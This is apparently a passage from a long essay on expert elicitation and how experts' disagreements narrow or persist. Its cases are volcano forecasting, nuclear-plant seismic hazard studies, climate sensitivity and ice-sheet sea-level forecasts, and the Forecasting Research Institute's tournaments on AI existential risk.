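Active volcanoes suit expert elicitation unusually well. A panel that forecasts 20 scenarios twice a year can check about 200 forecasts within six years, though many will overlap. Its members can all see the same seismic and gas data, so fewer of their disagreements come from different information. An overconfident expert may find out within months. Organizers could use the forecast results to update the experts' weights, but in 2006 Aspinall still described the Montserrat weights as based on questions written in the first weeks of the crisis.

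The procedure probably helped most with misunderstood questions and overlooked evidence. Aspinall writes that implausible results usually pointed to differences in reasoning or experience, or to inconsistent readings of the data, which the group could then address. But neither he nor Aspinall and Wadge report how far the experts' answers converged, so we have no measurement to support the claim that elicitation narrowed their disagreements.

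The elicitation also kept some disagreement out of public view. Experts answered semi-confidentially, and event trees for the public usually left out the uncertainty ranges. Aspinall thought the ranges did not help people understand the forecasts. This protected the scientists from a quarrel like the one on Guadeloupe, but residents couldn't tell from these trees how unsure the experts were. The committee later published its full technical reports.

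Disputes about acceptable risk remained. Aspinall and Wadge note that no one had established, on Montserrat or elsewhere, how much volcanic risk is tolerable, and more accurate probabilities can't settle that question.

Feedback also did little to resolve disagreement about extreme events. In December 1997 the Montserrat panel considered an explosion 100 times as intense as the largest so far. Montserrat had no record of one, and many members thought it was the wrong type of volcano to produce one, but none would call it impossible. Suppose one expert had given such an explosion a 1% chance each year and another 0.01%. After 14 years without one, the evidence would favor the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.15. Waiting is even less informative for hazards assessed over thousands of years, such as an eruption through the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

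## What did nuclear safety learn from experts who disagreed?

Nuclear engineers need probabilities for accidents that have rarely or never happened, so they can't check their forecasts every few months as volcanologists can. The first full attempt to estimate these probabilities was the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen and his team traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and multiplied the probabilities along each sequence. Many components had no good failure records, so the team also used expert estimates. The team documented its sources, so readers could see that experts' estimates for the same component sometimes differed by orders of magnitude.

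In 1978 a review group under physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method of the Reactor Safety Study but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Critics later objected to the use of experts in the 1987 draft of NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of five US plants. For the final 1990 version, the organizers gave panels of experts training in probability and time to study the evidence. They interviewed each expert individually and averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. Readers could trace a probability back to the reasoning behind it, but they still didn't know whether the experts were well calibrated.

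The Commission and its European counterparts used calibration questions in a joint study of accident consequences in the 1990s. Panels estimated how radioactive material would spread through the air, settle on the ground, enter food and harm people. Some calibration questions were about field experiments in which researchers had released a tracer and measured it downwind. The analysts could therefore compare weighting experts by their performance on these questions with weighting them equally. But the field's most instructive disagreement was about earthquakes, and nobody can run such an experiment for an earthquake that strikes a given reactor once in 100,000 years.

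### Two answers for the same plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard, like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) studied 56 of them for the nuclear industry. Both groups estimated the yearly probability that shaking at each site would exceed a given strength.

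Livermore questioned 11 experts on how often earthquakes occur and five on how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. EPRI organized its earthquake experts into six teams and had its own analysts weight three models of ground motion. Some people took part in both studies, and the experts' inputs broadly overlapped.

Livermore and EPRI ranked the sites in much the same order, but Hanks (1997) reports in *Imperfect science* that their mean estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites. Hanks adds that the medians generally agreed, but when a National Research Council panel plotted three sites, Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of them. Livermore's uncertainty ranges were also much wider.

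A mean can be far above a median when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Suppose four experts each put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth expert puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 21 in 100,000, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. If the fifth expert had instead said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been 0.8 in 100,000, close to the others' estimate.

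### What caused the gap?

Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy compared the two studies for Livermore in *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*. The National Research Council panel lists three causes of the disagreement that Livermore identified. The groups ignored earthquakes below different minimum magnitudes, they used different models of ground motion, and only Livermore corrected for local soil. The minimum magnitude determines which earthquakes count, so the groups were partly answering different questions. The choice of ground-motion model is closer to a real scientific dispute. But the panel pointed out that this list didn't explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

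Further work at Livermore traced much of the gap to the way its own researchers had questioned the experts. Seismologists describe the yearly number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − bm.

Livermore's questionnaire had asked experts to estimate a and b and the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply one earthquake of at least magnitude 4 every ten years and one of at least magnitude 7 every 10,000 years. He also gives ranges of 2.5 to 3.5 for a and 0.8 to 1.2 for b. If the analyst lets a and b vary independently, the highest rate at magnitude 7 is about 6,300 times the lowest. But the record of small earthquakes rules out most combinations of a and b. If that record fixes the rate at magnitude 4, the same range for b makes the highest rate at magnitude 7 only about 16 times the lowest.

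Livermore interviewed the experts again in 1992 and 1993. This time it showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at one small and one large magnitude. Sobel reports in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that every expert's uncertainty about these rates shrank considerably, while their preferred values barely moved. Livermore also asked its experts for new estimates of ground motion. Together the changes cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The new earthquake rates accounted for a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion estimates for a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

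The mean could fall this far without a change in best estimates because it depends on the width of the distribution. If the logarithm of the hazard follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (using natural logarithms), then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The mean is about 12 times the median when the 85th percentile is ten times the median, but only 1.8 times the median when the 85th percentile is three times the median. An expert who narrows her range this much lowers the mean almost sevenfold without changing her median. Much of the apparent dispute about earthquakes was therefore about how uncertain to be, and badly designed questions had enlarged it.

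One expert's extreme answer can also dominate a panel's result when all experts are weighted equally. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, which means total destruction, would occur across a whole region of the United States.

The National Research Council panel reported that the gap between the two studies' mean estimates fell from orders of magnitude to small factors after the new interviews. The largest remaining differences were at sites with few earthquakes and sites on soil. Within each study, experts still disagreed about where earthquakes could start and how the ground would respond, because they lacked data that could not be obtained by asking them better questions.

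This is strong evidence that elicitation can create disagreement, but it doesn't show that the estimates the two groups converged on were right. Livermore revised its study and EPRI did not, so the comparison can't show whether EPRI's ranges were too narrow. Before asking the new questions, the researchers also told the experts what had been wrong with the earlier ones, and this may have encouraged narrower answers.

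### How the SSHAC process works

In 1993 the Commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to reconcile the two studies, but its seven members soon decided to write guidance for future studies instead. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, conclude that differences between hazard studies come mainly from procedure. The committee based this conclusion on a broad review of past studies and did not try to trace every error in the two that had prompted its work.

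The SSHAC process aims to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that informed scientists would defend, rather than make them agree on one model. An *integrator*, one person or a small team, takes responsibility for the resulting distribution. The committee defined four levels of study, with costs that rise at each level and can exceed a million dollars.

| Level | Who evaluates the evidence, and how |
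|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator weighs the published models. |
| 2 | The integrator also questions scientists who proposed the models or know the site. |
| 3 | The integrator brings these scientists together to debate in workshops. |
| 4 | A panel of experts evaluates the evidence, and an integrator who also runs the discussions combines their evaluations. |

The process separates roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, and a *resource expert* explains a data set or method. An *evaluator* has to weigh all the models, including any she proposed. A scientist may switch roles during a study, but everyone should know which role she is playing. If a panel member can't stop acting as a proponent, the integrator may remove her under rules the panel discussed in advance.

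A Level 4 study begins by selecting issues and experts and giving everyone the same data. Proponents then present their models in workshops, where the panel questions them. Each panelist gives a best estimate and an uncertainty range, sees how these affect the calculated hazard, and can revise them. Panelists then estimate what the wider scientific community would conclude from the same information. The integrator combines the results. Outside reviewers follow the work from the start.

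In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model to use. But when they could divide weight among several models, they chose very similar weights. Asking each expert only for the best model would have exaggerated their disagreement.

*Logic trees* keep missing knowledge apart from chance. Each branch represents a possible answer to a scientific question, with a weight for its credibility. A path through the tree fixes all these answers and produces one estimate of hazard:

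yearly rate of strong shaking = Σ (yearly rate of earthquakes from a source × share of them that shake the site strongly).

The sum covers all sources of earthquakes. Each path's estimate already includes random variation in the size and location of earthquakes and in the shaking they cause. The spread between paths represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose evaluators give a 60% chance that a fault near a plant is active. They also give 70% weight to one ground-motion model and 30% to another that predicts strong shaking three times as often. The four paths might look like this:

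| Is the fault active? | Ground-motion model | Weight | Strong shaking per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | First | 42% | 20 |
| Yes | Second | 18% | 60 |
| No | First | 28% | 2 |
| No | Second | 12% | 6 |

The weighted mean is about 20 per 100,000 years. It rises to 32 if geologists dig a trench and find that the fault is active, and falls to 3.2 if they find that it is inactive. The threefold difference between the ground-motion models remains either way. A logic tree can therefore show which disagreement a study would resolve and how much that would change the estimate, if the evaluators have included the right branches.

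### Should tested experts count for more?

Cooke would weight experts by how well they do on calibration questions. SSHAC prefers to create conditions in which equal weights are reasonable, and its integrator need not follow any fixed formula. Budnitz and colleagues argue that existing formulas leave out important considerations, and that a regulator or a court could easily challenge a judgment about who the best expert is. They think equal weights make sense if the experts are equally credible, rely on the same evidence to a similar degree and represent the wider community fairly. SSHAC's workshops deliberately increase the overlap in what the experts know. In the partial-information model described earlier, a simple average is the best combination once people share all their evidence.

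They also give an example in which fixed weights would hide the reason for a disagreement. Two experts give different distributions because one trusts evidence that the other considers irrelevant. After studying their arguments, the integrator decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant for low values of the quantity but could matter for moderate ones. No single pair of weights can express this conclusion, so the integrator draws a new curve, explains it and asks both experts to respond.

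The committee would allow lower weights for outliers who can't support their views with data or reasoning. If one member of a five-person panel holds a view that only one in a hundred informed experts shares, the integrator can give it a weight of 1% instead of 20%. In the example with four estimates of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 1,000, this would reduce the mean from 21 to 2 in 100,000. But a rare view isn't necessarily wrong. Budnitz and colleagues also see no need to reduce an expert's weight if it wouldn't change the result, so an integrator has more reason to challenge an alarming outlier than a reassuring one.

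The dispute with Cooke is mainly about what the final distribution should represent. Suppose 80 of 100 informed seismologists put a yearly hazard at 1 in 100,000 and the other 20 put it at 10 in 100,000. A distribution that represents the whole community's views would have a mean of 2.8 in 100,000. If calibration questions showed that only the 20 were well calibrated, Cooke's method would move the estimate close to 10 in 100,000. An SSHAC integrator could use the test results as evidence, but the process doesn't require a test.

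Cooke's objection is serious because most of the experts in the 33 newer studies were poorly calibrated. If a whole community is overconfident, even a perfect summary of its views will be too. SSHAC's workshops and comparisons with earthquake records can expose some errors, but the integrator has no score to show whether they did. But calibration questions about frequent, moderate earthquakes may not identify the people who best understand rare, large ones. A study could use both methods by testing the evaluators and publishing the hazard with and without performance weights.

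### Did the estimates hold up?

The committee set two standards for its process. Independent groups that follow it should get results whose uncertainty ranges overlap, and a study's results should stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appears.

An early trial of the new process covered two US plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 194* compares the results with Livermore's revised estimates. The trial's hazard estimate was higher than Livermore's for the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee and slightly lower for the Vogtle plant in Georgia. There was no outside standard of accuracy, so the trial couldn't show which estimates were better.

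The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the yearly probability that shaking would exceed the level a plant was designed for. According to its *Issue 199*, the typical figure across 29 sites later rose from 1 in 100,000 to between 6 and 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. For its safety assessment, the Commission ran the calculations separately with EPRI's 1989 hazard estimates, Livermore's from 1994 and a set based on the US Geological Survey's 2008 work, to see whether its conclusions depended on which set it used.

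Actual earthquakes provide only a weak test. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its design level at some frequencies, though the reactors shut down safely. If each of the 69 sites had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such shaking per year, the probability of at least one case in 30 years would be about 2%. At 6.5 in 100,000 it would be about 13%. The earthquake is only weak evidence for the higher figure, because a few sites with unusually high hazard could account for most of the risk.

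The Swiss study PEGASOS, finished in 2004, applied the full Level 4 process to the country's four nuclear plant sites. Its hazard estimates were much higher than earlier Swiss ones, and its uncertainty ranges were wide. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued in 2005 that the procedure had inflated the uncertainty and therefore the mean hazard. His employer had an interest in a lower estimate, but the Livermore case shows that this kind of error can happen.

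The plant owners then paid for a revision, carried out from 2008 to 2013, that used new measurements of the ground beneath the plants and newer ground-motion models. It lowered the estimated hazard. However, the Swiss regulator did not accept the revised model of where and how often earthquakes occur, and substituted one from the Swiss Seismological Service. New data had reduced one part of the uncertainty, but the regulator still had to choose between models of earthquake sources.

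Two expert panels estimated the annual chance that a volcano would erupt through the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. In 1996, ten experts arrived at a mean of about 1.5 in 100 million. In 2008, after surveys and drilling had provided new evidence about buried volcanic rock nearby, a panel of eight arrived at about 3 in 100 million. A twofold change is small for such a rare event, but several people served on both panels, so the similar results are weak evidence that an independent group would get a similar answer.

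US rules let the repository's planners ignore events with a yearly probability below 1 in 100 million. Both means were above this limit, although part of the first panel's uncertainty range was below it. The planners therefore had to analyze an eruption even though the experts had not settled how likely one was.

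## What has expert elicitation shown about disagreement in climate science?

Climate scientists who disagree still accept the same physics and work from the same temperature and satellite records, so pooling their information should remove less of their disagreement than it would in many other fields. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* points out that elicitation can account for known flaws in computer models of the climate, and so may give a fuller picture of the uncertainty than the models do. Researchers have questioned successive panels of experts, particularly about how much the planet will warm and how much its ice sheets will raise sea levels.

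### Sixteen experts on warming

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the average surface temperature would eventually rise if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists, who each gave a probability distribution for climate sensitivity. Most gave best estimates of roughly 2 to 4 °C, with wide ranges. One expert expected only about 0.3 °C and was nearly certain of it.

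Averaging the 16 experts' distributions with equal weight would have given about a 6% chance (one in 16) of almost no warming, which 15 of the experts thought very unlikely and the other thought nearly certain. Morgan and Keith instead published the distributions side by side, and Keith later argued against combining experts' judgments in such cases.

Observed warming has since largely settled the dispute with the outlier. Carbon dioxide is now about 50% above its preindustrial level. Because warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, a sensitivity of 0.3 °C would imply less than 0.2 °C of warming so far, but the planet has warmed by well over 1 °C. Other influences on temperature complicate the comparison, but not by enough to make the low estimate plausible. The differences among the other 15 experts were much harder to resolve.

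### Would more research help?

Morgan and Keith also asked their experts to design a 15-year research program with a budget of a billion dollars a year, and then to say how it might change their uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Every expert saw some chance that the uncertainty would grow by more than a quarter, with probabilities ranging from 8% to 40%.

This is consistent with Bayesian reasoning. By the law of total variance, an expert can't expect evidence to increase her variance on average, but she can expect that some possible findings would increase it. Suppose she is 80% sure that she understands how clouds respond to warming. If she does, the standard deviation of her forecast should be 1 °C, and if she doesn't, it should be 2 °C around the same mean. Her overall standard deviation is now about 1.3 °C. Research that confirms her understanding would reduce it by about a fifth,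 and research that refutes it would raise it by more than half. She should therefore think there is a 20% chance that she will become much less certain.

In *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 climate scientists. The researchers specified how much extra energy greenhouse gases would trap in each scenario, so the experts didn't have to guess at future emissions. The experts' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 in a moderate scenario still ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and some of their interquartile ranges did not overlap. Ten of the 14 gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. All 14 ranked cloud response as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperature, and most expected 20 more years of research to reduce their uncertainty only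 modestly.

Research eventually narrowed the estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, though for a long time pessimists about such research seemed to be right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in its 1995 report. It raised the lower limit to 2 °C in 2007 and moved it back to 1.5 °C in 2013. Scientists then combined three lines of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and ancient climates. By 2020 they had put a two-thirds probability on a range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and in 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Values below 2 °C are hard to reconcile with any of the three lines, and the amount of cooling in the last ice age is strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C.

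Whether the experts of 2010 were too pessimistic depends on which new range one uses. The width fell from 3 °C to 1.3 °C in the main analysis, but only to 2.2 °C (2.3 to 4.5 °C) when the analysts allowed for other priors and for uncertainties they could not easily quantify. The narrower range still depends on judgments about which evidence to trust and how to model it. It is also a collective range, and nobody has measured how much each of the 14 experts has narrowed their own range since 2010.

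Experts on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, were more hopeful about research. Zickfeld, Morgan and others interviewed 12 of them for a 2007 paper. Eight saw a real chance that 4 °C of warming by 2100 would trigger a collapse of the circulation, and three put that chance above 40%. The panel expected a well-designed research program to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

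Almost two decades later, researchers still dispute the risk. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that the circulation weakened but did not collapse completely in 34 climate models under extreme conditions. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that its northern part often shut down after 2100 in longer simulations. Some of this conflict comes from different time horizons and definitions of a collapse, which the two groups could resolve by talking. It is harder to settle whether the models respond realistically to meltwater. Experts' forecasts of how much research will help are also uncertain, and in these two cases they seem to have erred in opposite directions.

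### Forecasting the ice sheets

An ice sheet gains mass from snow and loses it through surface melting and through glaciers that flow into the sea. Glaciologists understand surface melting fairly well, but they know much less about how fast the glaciers could flow if the ocean eroded the floating *ice shelves* that hold them back.

In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) used the classical model to forecast how much the ice sheets will add to sea level between 2010 and 2100. They invited 26 experts in 2010, of whom 14 answered, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. When the experts were weighted by performance, their pooled forecast had a median of 29 cm and a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm.

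They also asked whether the recent loss of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica was part of a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. With equal weights, the pooled probability of a trend was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012. With performance-based weights, it rose from 34% to 50%. The choice of weights affected both whether the panel seemed to favor a trend and whether its view seemed to change between the two years.

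Bamber and Aspinall used only four calibration questions, and they acknowledged that more would have been better. Four questions can hardly separate a good judge of uncertainty from a very bad one. Dan, the overconfident expert in the earlier example, scored 0.0001 on 20 questions. If he showed the same pattern on four questions, with one true answer in each interval, he would score 0.25, and the highest possible score would be 0.84.

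### A dispute about how to represent disagreement

In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (2015), de Vries and van de Wal objected that the published range concealed how little the experts agreed about the worst case. For both parts of Antarctica, the performance-weighted upper estimates were far above the typical expert's. A few experts who gave very high estimates had also received high weights.

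The upper end also depended on assumptions that the experts had not made. They had estimated the rate of sea-level rise in 2100, not the total rise by then. To get a total, Bamber and Aspinall fitted a curve to three quantiles for each ice sheet, added the ice sheets together and assumed that the rate would increase steadily over the century. De Vries and van de Wal showed that the same answers could give a 95% quantile from about 70 to 120 cm, depending on the minimum assumed for the fitted curves.

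They proposed treating all experts equally and reporting how much they differ about each quantile. With this approach, the middle estimate of the 95% quantile was 53 cm, and half the estimates lay between 38 and 77 cm.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that their critics had misdescribed the weights, which came from the calibration questions, not the experts' self-ratings. They also argued that the alternative amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, which often produces badly calibrated pools.

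The second argument is partly right. De Vries and van de Wal fitted a curve to the whole spread of opinion and kept that spread in their results, rather than simply averaging the answers. But their 53 cm is a typical expert's upper limit, and it could badly mislead a planner who reads it as the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded. Suppose four experts each give a 5% chance to a rise above 50 cm and a fifth gives it 50%. The typical expert's 95% quantile is 50 cm, but averaging the five probabilities gives a 14% chance of exceeding it.

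Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke's reply was weaker on the fitted curve. They explained that their software did not need an externally chosen minimum, but accepted that other curves were possible. A later modeling study, *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, also found that forecasts for Antarctica depended considerably on how analysts interpreted the experts' answers, especially in the tails.

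### The 2018 workshops

In a larger study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Aspinall and Cooke, questioned 22 experts at two workshops in 2018, one in Washington, DC, and one near London. The design dealt with several of the earlier problems. The experts answered 16 calibration questions and forecast cumulative totals instead of rates. They also made conditional forecasts for two fixed warming paths, reaching 2 °C and 5 °C above preindustrial levels in 2100, so that disagreement about climate sensitivity would not affect their answers about ice.

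Misunderstandings still occurred. Bamber and colleagues explain in the supplement that one expert used different definitions of the main processes and another misread the baseline, and the analysts excluded both. Four experts counted all the ice flowing into the sea, although ice already below sea level contributes much less to sea-level rise. One of the four had a high weight, so the analysts corrected that expert's answers using an ice-sheet model.

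Calibration scores for the remaining 20 experts ranged from 0.52 to about 0.00000001. The weights that did best on the calibration questions would have relied on two experts, both from the US workshop. To represent both workshops, the analysts instead included all eight experts who scored above 0.01, though the top two still received 58% of the weight.

The pooled forecast of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 had a median of 26 cm and a 90% range of 3 to 81 cm for 2 °C of warming. For 5 °C, the median was 51 cm and the range was 7 to 178 cm. The 95th percentile for total sea-level rise at 5 °C, which also includes mountain glaciers, the expansion of warmer water and other sources, was 238 cm.

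The supplement shows how much the weights mattered. These figures are for 5 °C of warming and leave out about 8 cm of sea level rise that the ice sheets would add if they kept losing ice at their 2000 to 2010 rate.

| Pool | Processes treated as | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | Independent | 12 cm | 81 cm | 177 cm |
| Best-scoring pool, performance weights | Independent | 1 cm | 51 cm | 130 cm |
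| Eight experts, equal weights | Linked | −1 cm | 46 cm | 179 cm |
| Eight experts, performance weights | Linked | −1 cm | 43 cm | 170 cm |

Once the analysts had chosen which experts to include, the exact weights made little difference. Excluding low-scoring experts made a much larger difference, because they tended to expect more ice loss. On the calibration questions, the performance-weighted pool of eight experts scored 0.63 and the equal-weight pool of all 20 scored 0.13, but this comparison favors the weighted pool because the analysts used the same questions to set its weights. A low score doesn't show whether an expert exaggerates future ice loss or only gives ranges that are too narrow, and these faults have opposite implications for a city planning its sea defenses.

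The organizers may also have influenced the answers. Before the workshops, they sent every participant a briefing note that included pooled forecasts from an earlier exercise and said that relying on the well-calibrated experts had lowered those forecasts. An expert unsure where to begin could have started from them.

### Where the long upper tail came from

The ice sheets' total contribution to sea-level rise can be very high only if several sources of ice loss are large at the same time. If the contributions from the three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) were independent, the chance that all of them would exceed their own 95% quantiles would be about one in 8,000, but if they always rose and fell together, it would be 5%. Bamber and colleagues therefore asked experts, for example, how likely surface melting in Greenland was to exceed its 95% quantile if glacier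 flow there did. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

Antarctica contributed most of the sea-level rise in the extreme outcomes. In the 5 °C scenario, it contributed 33 cm of the 67 cm average, but 134 cm of the 194 cm average in the worst tenth of outcomes. Bamber and colleagues attribute this to processes that could suddenly accelerate. In *marine ice-cliff instability*, for example, the loss of an ice shelf exposes a cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight and exposes another one behind it. The same team's follow-up, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022), identifies the support that ice shelves give to glaciers as the main uncertainty about the flow of Antarctic ice this century.

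Projections of Antarctica's contribution to sea level depend heavily on whether a model includes cliff collapse. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* describes a simple model without it, which gives a median contribution of 7 cm by 2100 and a 90% range of −1 to 29 cm. The paper compares this with a 2016 model by Robert DeConto and David Pollard that included cliff collapse and gave an average of 64 cm or 105 cm, depending on how high they assumed the sea had stood in a warm period about three million years ago. The experts' forecasts for Antarctica fell between those of models with and without cliff collapse, as one would expect from people who were unsure whether it would happen.

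DeConto was at the Washington workshop, so the others there must have known the argument for cliff collapse. At both workshops the experts discussed the target questions before answering alone. On the second day they saw the provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore probably didn't come from differences in information, though some experts may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

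Experts had followed the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets through the same years of satellite data, but the evidence narrowed their disagreement only about Greenland. By 2018, 18 of the 22 experts attributed Greenland's faster ice loss largely or entirely to outside causes such as climate change, a marked shift from the earlier panel. For West Antarctica, seven favored natural variability, seven favored outside causes and eight gave the two equal weight.

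Uncertainty about future sea level nevertheless grew. The 2012 answers implied a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm for a world that the experts expected to be about 3.5 °C warmer, while a comparable range from 2018, for 5 °C of warming, was −1 to 170 cm. The comparison is rough because the warming, the questions and the panels all differed, but Bamber and colleagues conclude that uncertainty had grown for a given amount of warming. They call this "negative learning" and attribute it to research that revealed new ways for ice to be lost. Morgan and Keith's experts had thought that research might similarly increase uncertainty about climate sensitivity.

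### How the IPCC used the results

In its sixth assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC kept the experts' forecast separate from its main projections. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise in sea level of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, based on processes it thought models could represent with at least medium confidence. It also published a second range, 63 to 160 cm, which drew on the 2018 elicitation and a model with ice-cliff collapse. The IPCC labeled this range "low confidence" and warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters.

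The two ranges start at the same value and differ only at the top, so a reader can see how much of the uncertainty comes from poorly understood ice processes. A single pooled range would have hidden this. However, the IPCC gave no probability that the second range is the right one to use, so someone building a sea wall has to estimate it themselves.

### Why the calibration questions could not settle it

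One calibration question in the first ice-sheet study asked how much mass Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009–2010. An expert who answers such questions well knows the field and judges her own uncertainty sensibly. But suppose one expert gives runaway cliff collapse a 30% chance this century and another gives it 3%. If neither expects it to begin for decades, they could give the same answers to every question based on existing ice measurements and get the same scores. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes the general point that it is difficult to calibrate experts on poorly understood processes that nobody has observed.

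Evidence about the process itself is more useful. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica after the loss of its ice shelf and found no runaway cliff collapse this century. The result weakens the case for the most extreme forecasts, but it covers only one glacier and depends on the model's assumptions about how ice breaks.

An observation can also start a new dispute. In 2025 Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported that Hektoria Glacier, on the Antarctic Peninsula, had retreated about 8 km in two months in late 2022. They think the ice had been resting on a flat part of the seabed and broke up quickly once it thinned enough to float. If so, larger glaciers on similar ground might retreat much faster than most models allow. Other glaciologists doubt that the ice was resting on the seabed. Rapid loss of ice that was already floating would be much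 less surprising. Both sides have the same satellite record but disagree about where it shows the glacier beginning to float.

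## What evidence would narrow the disagreement about AI risk?

It is less obvious what evidence would narrow disagreement about AI risk than disagreement about sea level, where glaciologists can name events they are waiting to see, such as the runaway collapse of an ice cliff. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify such evidence for AI risk, first by having forecasters try to persuade one another and then by asking which events would change their minds.

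### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. They worked alone at first, then in teams from their own group, then in teams drawn from both groups. In the last stage they read what another team had written.

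According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. They could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had discussed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), so for distant dates they instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast.

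The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after four months of discussion.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone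 with a sound but unusual theory of the long run would show it too. Their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain without bias.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that tested this. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that ought to change their minds.

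The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI. The organizers expected these participants to give estimates above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's views.

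The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Expressed as odds, the medians differed by a factor of 333 at the start and 208 at the end, so the gap narrowed by about 8% on a logarithmic scale.

Some of that movement was a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one credited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

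If the two sides had started from a shared prior and differed only in what they knew, eight weeks of exchanging arguments should have closed much more of the gap. So differences in information that people can put into words probably explain little of the disagreement. But these 22 people were chosen because their views were far apart, and more typical experts might have more to learn from one another.

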